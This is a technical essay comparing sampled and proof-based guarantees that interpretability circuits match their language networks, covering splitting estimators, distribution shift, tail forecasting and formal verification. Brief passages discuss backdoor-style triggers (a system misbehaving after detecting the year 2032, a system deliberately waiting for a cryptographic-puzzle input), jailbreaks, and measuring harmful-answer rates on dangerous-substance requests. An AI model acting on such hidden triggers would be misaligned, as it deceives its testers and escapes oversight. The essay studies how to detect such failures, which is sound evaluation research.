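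If a property can't be violated, the threshold never reaches 0 and the algorithm runs forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and return zero. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A returned zero means only that the run's estimate fell below the minimum. It doesn't bound the true probability, since the particles may have missed a region where the network fails. A positive estimate is better supported because it comes with actual inputs that violate the property. Webb and colleagues also warn that the method may be unsuitable where an adversary chooses the inputs, because even an extremely improbable failure matters in that setting.

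### Splitting on a language network's internal states

Unlike images, text can't be changed by tiny amounts, and replacing one word may change the score abruptly. Parulekar and Liu avoid this by changing the network's internal state just before the output, which is a list of 512 numbers in the networks they tested. They use Wu and Hilton's benchmark to estimate how often an unlikely token becomes the network's top prediction.

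They record this state for 65,536 random inputs and "whiten" the results, changing the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. Then they choose a prior, a simple distribution to use in place of the real distribution of states. In this prior, the coordinates are independent and each follows a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than a bell curve does.

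The 2,000 particles start as recorded states. A particle's score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. Between levels, each particle takes 900 steps of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. Each step combines random noise with a small push along the gradient of the log prior. The push keeps particles near typical states, while the rising thresholds move them towards the target. The algorithm rejects any step that brings the score below the threshold, and tunes the step size to accept about 57% of proposals. In tuning experiments, a plain random walk had about twice the loss despite taking twice as many steps.

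#### The loss function

Parulekar and Liu call their replacement for Wu and Hilton's loss the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, then, in its basic form,

loss = p^(a−2) × ∫ (t − p) / (t + c)^a dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The integral adds up the distance from the truth at each point between the truth and the estimate, with more weight near zero. A larger a penalizes underestimates more. The small constant c keeps the loss finite at zero, and the factor in front gives the same relative error about the same loss for rare and very rare events. The honest estimate always has the lowest expected loss. With a = 2 and c = 0, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's loss.

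For a true probability of one in 10 million and Parulekar and Liu's values of c, the losses are:

| Estimate | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 58 | 989 |
| Zero | 334 | 303,000 |

An auditor has good reason to treat zero as the worst estimate of a failure rate. If a failure has a probability of one in a million and a system runs a billion times, the failure will occur about 1,000 times. An auditor who overestimates the rate tenfold prepares for 10,000 failures and probably looks into the cause. An auditor who estimates zero expects none, however many times the system runs, and has no reason to look further. Seeing no failures in n plain runs at least limits the failure probability to about 3/n, but a zero from a search that got stuck gives no such limit.

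#### The reversal in the rankings

These are the average losses over the benchmark's eight input distributions:

| Method | a = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | a = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 857 |
| Independent-token-gradient sampler | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
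| Metropolis–Hastings sampler | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

The two importance samplers did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison but worst in Parulekar and Liu's, because they often return zero and Parulekar and Liu don't apply Wu and Hilton's correction to the estimates. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the published code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved the method's results.

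With a = 1.5, the near tie on the two-layer network comes from one distribution, hexadecimal strings, where splitting's loss was 273. Over the other seven distributions, its loss averaged 19, compared with 52 for quadratic logit decomposition. For events more common than about one in 2 million, however, quadratic logit decomposition did better on the two-layer and four-layer networks.

Quadratic logit decomposition does best with a = 2 because it tends to overestimate, but its estimates are not safe upper limits. Even a millionfold overestimate gives a loss of only about 13, but the method's average loss for hexadecimal strings on the two-layer network was 14,600, so some of its estimates must have been far too low. It is much faster than splitting, taking about 1.3 seconds per token on that network compared with 408.

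### Consistent but wrong

For an event with a probability of one in a billion, the ideal formula gives a relative error of between 10% and 15% at Parulekar and Liu's settings. Repeated runs agreed with each other to about that precision, but their average over five runs was often wrong by a large factor. The error of that average varied between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the network and distribution. A confidence interval based on repeated runs would therefore have been narrow and often far from the true probability.

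Parulekar and Liu looked for poor mixing and found little sign of it. Acceptance rates were close to the target, and scores became nearly independent within tens of steps, far fewer than the 900 available. These checks can't detect a region that no particle has visited, but a second experiment supports their view that the main problem is the prior. For 12 tokens on hexadecimal strings, they counted estimates at least 1,000 times too low:

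| Prior for each coordinate | Severe underestimates |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 92% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (the default) | 8% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |

A prior with fewer degrees of freedom produces extreme states more often. A prior that lets several coordinates be extreme at once also removed the severe underestimates. Someone testing a new network wouldn't know the right prior in advance, and if the prior were wrong, more particles or longer walks would only make the estimate more precise for the wrong distribution.

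Some states that the walk reaches may not correspond to any text. The estimate can then include failures that no input could cause, and the tester has no text on which to confirm them. Parulekar and Liu fit the prior to states from real inputs to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that it remains. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with tests on real inputs, not as certified bounds.

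### A proposal for circuits

Neither Webb and colleagues nor Parulekar and Liu test a circuit hypothesis, so the following method is a proposal. It moves sentences instead of internal states because a disagreement depends on the final states of both the intact and altered networks. Splitting on internal states would need a prior over pairs of states, and many of those pairs might be impossible for any real sentence to produce.

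For the indirect-object circuit with resample ablation, each particle is a pair of sentences, and the score can be the disagreement score from the previous section. To move a particle, the tester picks one slot in either sentence, such as a name or an object, and draws a new word from the list that D and Π use for that slot. If the draw uses the original probabilities, the tester can simply keep any change that leaves the score at or above the threshold. Occasionally replacing a whole sentence would give the particles a chance to reach isolated failures, although few such moves would succeed at high thresholds.

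Templates with short word lists can produce many identical pairs, and so tied scores. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) points out that the algorithm must be adapted when several particles share the lowest score, as can happen with Markov chains. The tester should multiply by the share of particles that reach the threshold, not by the share the tester intended to keep.

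Divergence would be a good score for a first trial. The largest divergence among uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's million pairs was 14.64, so the tester can again check the estimate against those pairs before relying on it for larger divergences. With 1,000 particles taking 100 steps between levels, estimating a probability of one in 100 million would need about 700,000 pairs, compared with about 1.4 billion for plain sampling at the same nominal error of 27%.

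For the final estimate, the tester should fix the thresholds found in a pilot and repeat the whole procedure with fresh particles. Any disagreement the procedure finds occurs on a real pair of sentences that anyone can run again. The tester should still compute the upper limit on p from plain draws and report the splitting estimate next to it.

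## Judging which inputs the sample covers

Importance sampling and splitting reach rarer failures than plain sampling, but they still estimate how often failures occur under the D the tester chose. People may use the network on inputs to which D gives little or no probability. Software engineers have long had the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. A tester who can limit how far the two environments differ can at least bound the change in reliability.

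### Two rules for moving a guarantee

Let D(x) be the probability of input x in testing and U(x) its probability in use. Suppose Π is the same in both, and let f(x) be the probability, over draws from Π, that the circuit and the network disagree on x. The failure rate is then p = Σ D(x) f(x) in testing and Σ U(x) f(x) in use.

If no input is more than M times likelier in use than in testing, then U(x) ≤ M · D(x) for every x, and

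failure rate in use = Σ U(x) f(x) ≤ M · Σ D(x) f(x) = M · p.

A thousand runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate p on the sampled distribution is at most 0.3%. If inputs can be up to 100 times likelier in use than in the sample (M = 100), the bound on the failure rate in use is 30%. To lower that bound to 1%, the tester has to show that p is at most 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Multiplying by M is no more cautious than necessary, because every failure might lie on inputs that are 100 times likelier in use.

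No finite M exists if some inputs occur in use but never in testing. The tester can then use the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. Since f(x) is at most 1,

failure rate in use − p = Σ (U(x) − D(x)) f(x) ≤ the sum of U(x) − D(x) over inputs with U(x) > D(x),

and that last sum is the total variation distance. The failure rate therefore grows by at most this distance.

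Both rules are valid, so the tester can take the smaller bound. Suppose the repeated name comes first in half of the test sentences but in 90% of the sentences in use. M is then 1.8, which raises the bound from 0.3% to 0.54%, while adding the total variation distance of 0.4 gives a useless bound of 40.3%. If instead 1% of the sentences in use follow a template that D never produces, M is infinite, but adding the total variation distance gives a bound of 1.3%.

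For free text, M is rarely small. If each of 20 words can be up to 1.5 times more likely in use, independently of the others, a whole sentence can be 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times more likely. A sample of real prompts can't establish M, because the prompt with the largest ratio may be too rare to appear in it.

### A failure that sampling cannot reach

Suppose D draws three tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the circuit disagrees with the network on exactly one sequence. D produces that sequence with probability (1/50,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. By the zero-failure formula, ruling out a failure this rare at 95% confidence would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ runs without a disagreement, or 12 years at a million runs per second. Any test short enough to run in practice will almost certainly miss the sequence, and its guarantee about the failure rate under D will still be true.

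The guarantee helps little if somebody knows the trigger sequence. If one prompt in 1,000 is the trigger, the failure rate in use is 0.1%, and M is about 10¹¹. Wu and Hilton say they study rare outputs because a shift in the inputs can make them much more common, especially when an adversary chooses the shift, as with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a network's safety training). A trigger can also occur without an adversary. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a system that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

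A bridge that holds at one load will normally hold at a slightly smaller one, so an engineer can infer many cases from a few tests. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software lacks this continuity because its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events. Small changes to an input can also break a circuit's agreement with the network, so *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses proofs that cover whole regions of inputs.

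### Circuits with good averages and bad tails

The trigger is an invented case, but published circuits also fail on inputs that look harmless. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso set out to judge circuits by their worst cases. Besides mixing all sentences freely, they tested a million pairs per circuit with the dataset's original, easier pairing. These are the divergences between circuit and network:

| Circuit | Mean, original pairing | Largest, original pairing | Mean, free mixing | Largest, free mixing |
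|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

If the network were certain of its answer, a divergence of 0.59 would mean the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean about 0.015%. The largest values come from random draws rather than a search for the worst pairs, so worse pairs may exist.

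In the ten worst indirect-object pairs listed for the original pairing, the network is always right and the circuit always predicts the repeated name. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to somebody. The network predicts "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob" by a wide margin. All ten sentences come from the same template, in which two people "had a lot of fun" somewhere. Only one pair in 10,000 had a divergence above 5.34, so a test with 1,000 pairs would have a 90% chance of including no pair that bad.

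With free mixing, seven of the ten worst docstring pairs took their inserted values from the same function, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit then predicted "file" for functions that have no such parameter. The greater-than circuit performed much better. Its largest divergences occurred when the original year was late in the century and the inserted one was early. The researchers say this was predictable, because few later years are possible for the original year and nearly all are possible for the inserted one. With the original pairing, the circuit's answers in the ten worst cases were all valid years, although in six its first choice differed from the network's.

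Even a million pairs cover only the inputs that D contains. The indirect-object sentences used eight objects, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso think the circuit could do very badly on sentences with other objects. In the free-mixing test, the million pairs came from only 1,000 original sentences and 1,000 replacements, so the researchers treat the pairs as 1,000 independent draws when they bound percentiles.

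Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) later compared whole variants of a task in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as versions with three people instead of two or in the passive voice. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three networks, then tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing on another variant only if it did worse than that variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

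Circuits carried over in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. They carried over both ways in none of the seven pairs for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, but in all nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence. In one case, in a network with 7 billion parameters, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list recovered 93% of the behaviour on that task but 27% when the question was about the eighth item. These are average scores, so they don't give failure rates, but they are a good reason not to extend a guarantee to a variant that D doesn't include.

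### Sampling each kind of input separately

If the tester can name the kinds of input that matter, stratified sampling ensures that the test includes each kind. The tester divides the inputs into groups, called strata, and draws a set number from each.

Suppose a necklace appears in one of every 1,000 sentences under D, so 1,000 ordinary draws will contain about one such sentence. If the tester instead draws 1,000 sentences with a necklace and 1,000 without, and sees no disagreement, both groups have failure rates of at most 0.3% at 95% confidence. Since both groups have to pass, each test can use the full δ. The bound then holds for any mixture of the two groups. Getting the same assurance from ordinary draws would take about a million runs.

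Stratifying saves no runs when the groups are equally common. With eight equally likely objects, 8,000 clean ordinary runs give an upper bound on p of 0.037%. For a user who writes only about necklaces, necklace sentences are eight times as likely, so the bound rises to 0.3%. A stratified sample with 1,000 clean runs for each object gives the same bound and also takes 8,000 runs.

The number of runs grows quickly when several features matter at once. Eight objects and 15 templates make 120 groups, which require 120,000 runs at 1,000 per group. Adding eight places would bring the total to 960,000. Within each group, the guarantee still depends on how D distributes the other features.

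Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did something similar after their test, when they sorted the indirect-object results by object and place. The worst divergences varied considerably between groups. For the docstring circuit, the researchers found no clear pattern to explain the failures. A tester can choose strata this way, but then needs a fresh sample to test them.

Rai and colleagues' grouping method might produce strata that nobody would think of. It estimates how much each connection contributes on each prompt, then groups prompts with similar patterns. In the seven cases where neither circuit worked on the other variant, between 87% and 100% of prompts landed in a group dominated by one variant. In the other cases, the groups were often no more informative than random ones. Rai and colleagues used the groups to find circuits, so using them to test circuits is still a proposal. The method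 also can't form a group from inputs missing from the pool.

### Widening the distribution

A tester who can't list the important kinds of input can make D deliberately broad. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2024) suggests two ways to do this when estimating how often an AI system behaves catastrophically. The tester can add random noise to ordinary inputs, or draw from the inputs that a red team (people hired to provoke failures) might produce, perhaps with help from other AI systems. If the red team has any chance of producing an input that causes a failure, the failure rate under D is above zero, even if the team never finds one.

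Under the transfer rule, spreading the same number of runs over more sources loosens the bound for each one. If half of the test inputs come from ordinary text and half from a red team's process, M = 2 for each source, so 1,000 clean runs bound the failure rate at 0.6% for either. With ten equally weighted sources, the bound for each is 3%. At the extreme, a uniform distribution over all strings includes every possible trigger, but at probabilities like the 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ above.

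Broad distributions also produce failures that don't matter. Xu notes that the bad inputs in random noise may be highly unrealistic and include only a small fraction of the bad inputs that arise in practice. A claim about how GPT-2 Small handles sentences about gifts between friends needn't hold for strings of random tokens, so a tester who adds noise may refute a broader claim than the one being tested.

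Xu worries most about a system that deliberately waits for an input it expects but the testers don't know about, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. Widening D won't help if the testers can't produce that input. Xu hopes to solve this by understanding the input distribution as well as the system does. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the related aim of developing an algorithm that would estimate a network's behaviour from an explanation of its structure. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read.

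### Forecasting from a small test to heavy use

Sometimes the inputs in use are of the same kind as those in the test, but far more numerous. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) uses a test on a few hundred prompts to predict the worst case among many thousands.

Their method needs a graded score for each prompt. They use the probability that the network gives a certain kind of bad answer to it, which can be tiny but still above zero. If that probability is r, the score is

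ψ = −log(−log r).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions, when ψ is high enough, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is close to the line aψ + b, where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores. Their estimate of the score that one prompt in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a.

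For example, suppose the worst 1% of prompts have r of at least 10⁻⁶ and the worst 0.1% have r of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, the exponent shrinks by another third each time prompts become ten times rarer, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst prompt in 100,000 should therefore get a bad answer about 1.7% of the time, even though no prompt in a test of 1,000 came near that figure.

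Jones and colleagues tried this on four Anthropic language models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence or keyword. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

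The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The method assumes that the prompts in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores lie on the straight part of the curve. Jones and colleagues checked it only on prompt sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. They give no error bounds, so the result is a forecast without a δ.

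Angell and colleagues show how fragile the assumption about the distribution can be. They had another language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make the requests better at drawing out harmful answers. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. They then used 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst cases in the other 70%. However, the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and the random split will usually have put rewordings of the same request in both.

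For a circuit, the tester could extend the line using the divergence itself as the score. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's percentiles for the original pairing allow a rough check of whether the tail is straight enough:

| Circuit | Exceeded by 1 in 100 | Exceeded by 1 in 1,000 | Straight-line forecast for 1 in a million | Largest in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 2.49 | 3.85 | 7.93 | 8.83 |
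| Docstring | 4.57 | 6.06 | 10.53 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The forecasts are fairly close for the first two circuits and too high for the third. This task is easier than a real forecast because the two percentiles come from the full million pairs. A small test would measure them much less precisely.

### The limits of testing alone

Even if the test inputs perfectly match the inputs in use, some requirements are too strict to verify by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that may fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average. If the computer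 handles ten inputs per second, the allowed failure probability per input is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is lower than the probability of the three-token trigger.

Such requirements can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the flight computer's limit, and finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the common faults first, so each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only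 once in 5,000 years of running. Anyone who repairs a circuit after each disagreement should expect the same diminishing returns.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. Circuit tests are closer to this case, because a computer can run many sentences at once. If a tester did 4.3 billion runs, as many as in Wu and Hilton's benchmark, and none failed, the tester could bound p at 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. At two billion requests a day, a failure rate at that bound would still mean more than one failure a day.

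One reply is that engineers never rely on tests alone, because they can combine the results with evidence from how they designed the system. Littlewood and Strigini agree that this lets engineers establish higher reliability, but conclude that the gain is too small for the strictest requirements. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that statistical tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, even though it highly recommends them at its most demanding safety level.

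Confidence in a circuit can depend much more on the design evidence than on the clean runs. Suppose the design evidence justifies a 90% probability that the circuit never disagrees with the network under D and Π, and a 10% probability that p is one in 100,000. The chance of a disagreement on the next run is then one in a million, far below the 0.3% upper bound that 1,000 clean runs can establish. Those 1,000 runs would raise the 90% only to 90.1%, because a circuit with p at one in 100,000 would nearly always pass them too. Raising it to 99.4% would take 300,000 clean runs.

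So nearly everything depends on whether the 90% is justified. It could be for a Tracr network, because researchers compiled the network from a known program. A proof that covers part of the input set would also count as evidence. But nobody designed GPT-2 Small's circuits, and its indirect-object circuit does worst on sentences that mention kisses or necklaces. A tester would have no reason to expect this from Wang and colleagues' account of the mechanism.

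## What worst-case proof adds and what it costs

Within its stated set of inputs, a worst-case guarantee has no ε or δ, unlike a sampled guarantee. It also takes less compute when that set is small.

### Sampling against exhaustive checking

Suppose D makes N inputs equally likely and the circuit fails on exactly one of them. By the zero-failure formula, ruling out such a failure at 95% confidence takes about 3N sampled runs without a failure, or 3 million runs for a million inputs. Running every input once takes only N runs and shows with certainty whether the circuit fails on any of them.

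Random draws are wasteful here because they repeat inputs. After 3 million draws, each input has come up three times on average, but about 5% have never come up. A tester who never repeats an input still needs 950,000 runs for 95% confidence. If the inserted values also vary, N is the number of combinations of input and intervention.

Sampling takes fewer runs than checking every input only when the tester accepts a weaker claim. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs fail takes 299 random samples without a failure, whether there are a million possible inputs or 10⁶⁰. Neither method can feasibly show that none of 10⁶⁰ inputs fails. A proof at that scale has to use some structure in the network that settles many inputs at once.

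### Proving agreement over a whole region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan did this for circuits in small image networks, in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They consider every image that differs from a given image by at most a small amount in each pixel. A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a fixed tolerance of the network's output on all of these images. For handwritten digits, each pixel value could change by up to 0.01, and the circuit's logit for the right digit had to stay within 2 of the network's.

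To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, setting everything outside the circuit to zero in the copy. They then use α,β-CROWN, a verification program, to compute limits on the joint network's outputs over the entire region. Layer by layer, the program replaces each nonlinear step with straight-line upper and lower limits. If the final limits are too loose to decide the question, it splits the problem into cases and tries again.

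The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and works backwards from the last layers. It removes a component whenever the program can prove that the remaining circuit still passes. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with an ordinary test, which only checks that the circuit stays within the tolerance on three images of one class.

| Images | Components in the network | Size of ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that pass over the region | Size of proved circuit | Time to find proved circuit |
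|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than half a second in each case. Proof therefore takes thousands of times as much computing, but adds at most about three components.

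The low pass rates are weak evidence about sampled guarantees, because three unaltered images are a very weak test. Testing a few thousand altered images drawn from the region would probably have caught many of these failures. The remaining failures would be those that occupy a tiny part of the region, and only proof can exclude them.

The second guarantee concerns the inserted values. A circuit is patching-robust if it matches the network on the given images when the other components are set to any values the network could produce from some image in the region. A proof of this covers every Π that inserts such values, so the tester doesn't have to choose one. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test. Finding a circuit with a proof took up to 90 minutes.

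The regions are small, and enlarging them takes more time and produces larger circuits. When each digit pixel could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the proved circuits contained 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average, and a circuit that includes nearly the whole network explains very little. Each circuit is also proved only for inputs close to three images, so a new photograph will almost never fall inside the region.

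### Four meanings of "minimal"

A proof that a circuit agrees with the whole network is interesting only if the circuit is small, because the whole network always agrees with itself. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four levels of minimality. A toy network with two yes-or-no inputs, a and b, and six parts can illustrate them. Part 1 computes b, parts 2 and 3 both compute a, parts 4 and 5 both compute a XOR b, and part 6 is always 0. The network combines all six by XOR. The duplicates cancel, so the output is b.

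| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | All six parts, although part 6 does nothing |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3, although 2 and 3 can go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | Part 1 |

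A search that removes one component at a time can stop too early, as it would at parts 1, 2 and 3 in the toy network. The search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never breaks a passing circuit. The toy network doesn't meet this condition, because part 1 passes alone but fails together with part 2. Hadad and colleagues proved that the condition holds when a circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust at once, provided that the patching region contains the input region and the network can produce any combination of the separate components' values.

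The strongest level uses a search for small groups of components whose removal breaks the whole network. Every valid circuit must contain at least one component from each group, so the size of the smallest set that does this is a lower limit on the size of any valid circuit. In some runs on the digit network, the search found a valid circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

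Like sampling, even the strictest proof doesn't identify the mechanism. Part 1 alone gives the right output on every input, and so do parts 2 and 4 together, although the two share no components. Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in their XOR networks.

### Short proofs and loose bounds

An earlier paper, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), used a circuit explanation to shorten a proof. The researchers trained 151 one-layer networks, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so they could check them all, and they found an average accuracy of 99.92%.

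They then tried to prove almost as much with less computation. In their explanation of the network, the head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. One proof uses the fact that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full sequence. Shorter proofs simplify the network further and assume every unexplained part takes its worst possible value.

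| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| A shorter proof | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than the first, and its bound is only slightly worse. The bound holds with certainty, so there is no δ, but it still allows an error rate ε of up to 4.7%, and the proof doesn't identify the inputs on which the network might be wrong. If a tester ran 1,000 random inputs and saw one error, the Clopper–Pearson limit would put the accuracy above 99.5% at 95% confidence, which is higher than the 95.3% the proof guarantees.

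The proof can also be used to test the explanation, because a wrong explanation gives a loose bound, though still a valid one. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly presents the method as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

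The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but the separate limits on each term guarantee only that the result lies between −2 and 2. In Gross and colleagues' networks, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. One simple pattern dominates the product, with a strength of about 7,800 against 13 for the next, so replacing the product with that pattern causes little error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the true error, and the accuracy bound became worthless.

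They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. If so, the problem should get worse with every layer. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* described both this approach and that of Hadad and colleagues as still working only on small networks.

### Attempts on language networks

One way around the obstacle is to change the network. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proved properties of a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark in a network the size of GPT-2 Small. Somani first replaced or removed the components hardest to reason about, and substituted short programs for the circuit's attention heads. In earlier experiments, a tiny network had learned to bypass such programs during further training, so Somani trained only the parts of the larger network that read the programs' output and froze the rest.

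The resulting circuit has three connections and gives the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Running each prompt once would have established that. The more interesting result covers infinitely many cases. Let m be the right mark's lead over the wrong one in logits, and let u₁, u₂, ... be the differences between the two marks' output weights. If each number in the final internal state changes by at most η, the lead shrinks by at most η × Σ|uᵢ|. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

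m > η × Σ|uᵢ|.

One comparison per prompt is enough to check every possible change of a given size, because the last step of the network is linear once the normalisation is removed. Somani completed the proofs for η = 0.01 on all the prompts in a total of 67 seconds.

The proofs apply to the rebuilt network, not to the one Somani started with. They may not extend to similar tasks either. In the task of choosing between square and curly closing brackets, the only circuit that was right on every prompt kept all 144 attention heads.

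Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, left the language networks unchanged and proved a more modest result. Researchers often interpret a layer by training a simpler replacement whose active features are easier to label. Ladner and Althoff bounded how far such replacements can stray from the real layers when words in the input are swapped for synonyms. In GPT-2, the bounds on this gap grew so much in the later layers that they think it rules out meaningful interpretation. They also searched directly for inputs that produce large gaps and found that the actual gaps grew too, so loose bounds were not the cause.

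Retraining one replacement with the verifier's bound as part of the training goal cut the proved gap by about 90%, but only two or three of the replacement's 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the strongest. Each proof covers one layer, over a region built from internal states that altered sentences had produced. Verifiers can't yet carry a region of inputs through the whole network, so the proofs may miss states that other synonyms would produce.

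### Hardness results and their limits

Better software might help, but some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that, for networks made of plain layers of neurons, finding a circuit of limited size that matches the network on a single given input is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

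Requiring the circuit to match on all inputs puts the problem in a class believed to be even harder, because the searcher must find a circuit for which no failing input exists. Restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't make either problem easy, and neither does accepting a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest or a method that finds the right answer only with high probability.

These results concern the hardest networks anyone could construct. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this. For single inputs, the problem is also close enough to well-studied logic puzzles that existing solvers may handle many cases.

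Weaker goals can be easy to meet. For example, finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input takes only about log₂(n) checks for n components, or eight checks for 144 attention heads. The method orders the components and uses binary search to find a point where removing one more breaks the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that common discovery methods mostly find circuits of this kind, which would explain why the circuits often contain useless parts and fail on new inputs.

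Deciding whether any input makes a given circuit fail is a separate problem. Hadad and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-hard even for piecewise-linear networks. With a limit of 45 seconds per query, the verifier timed out on up to 5% of the ordinary circuits in their main comparison. These limits don't apply to a sampled guarantee, because it doesn't cover every input.

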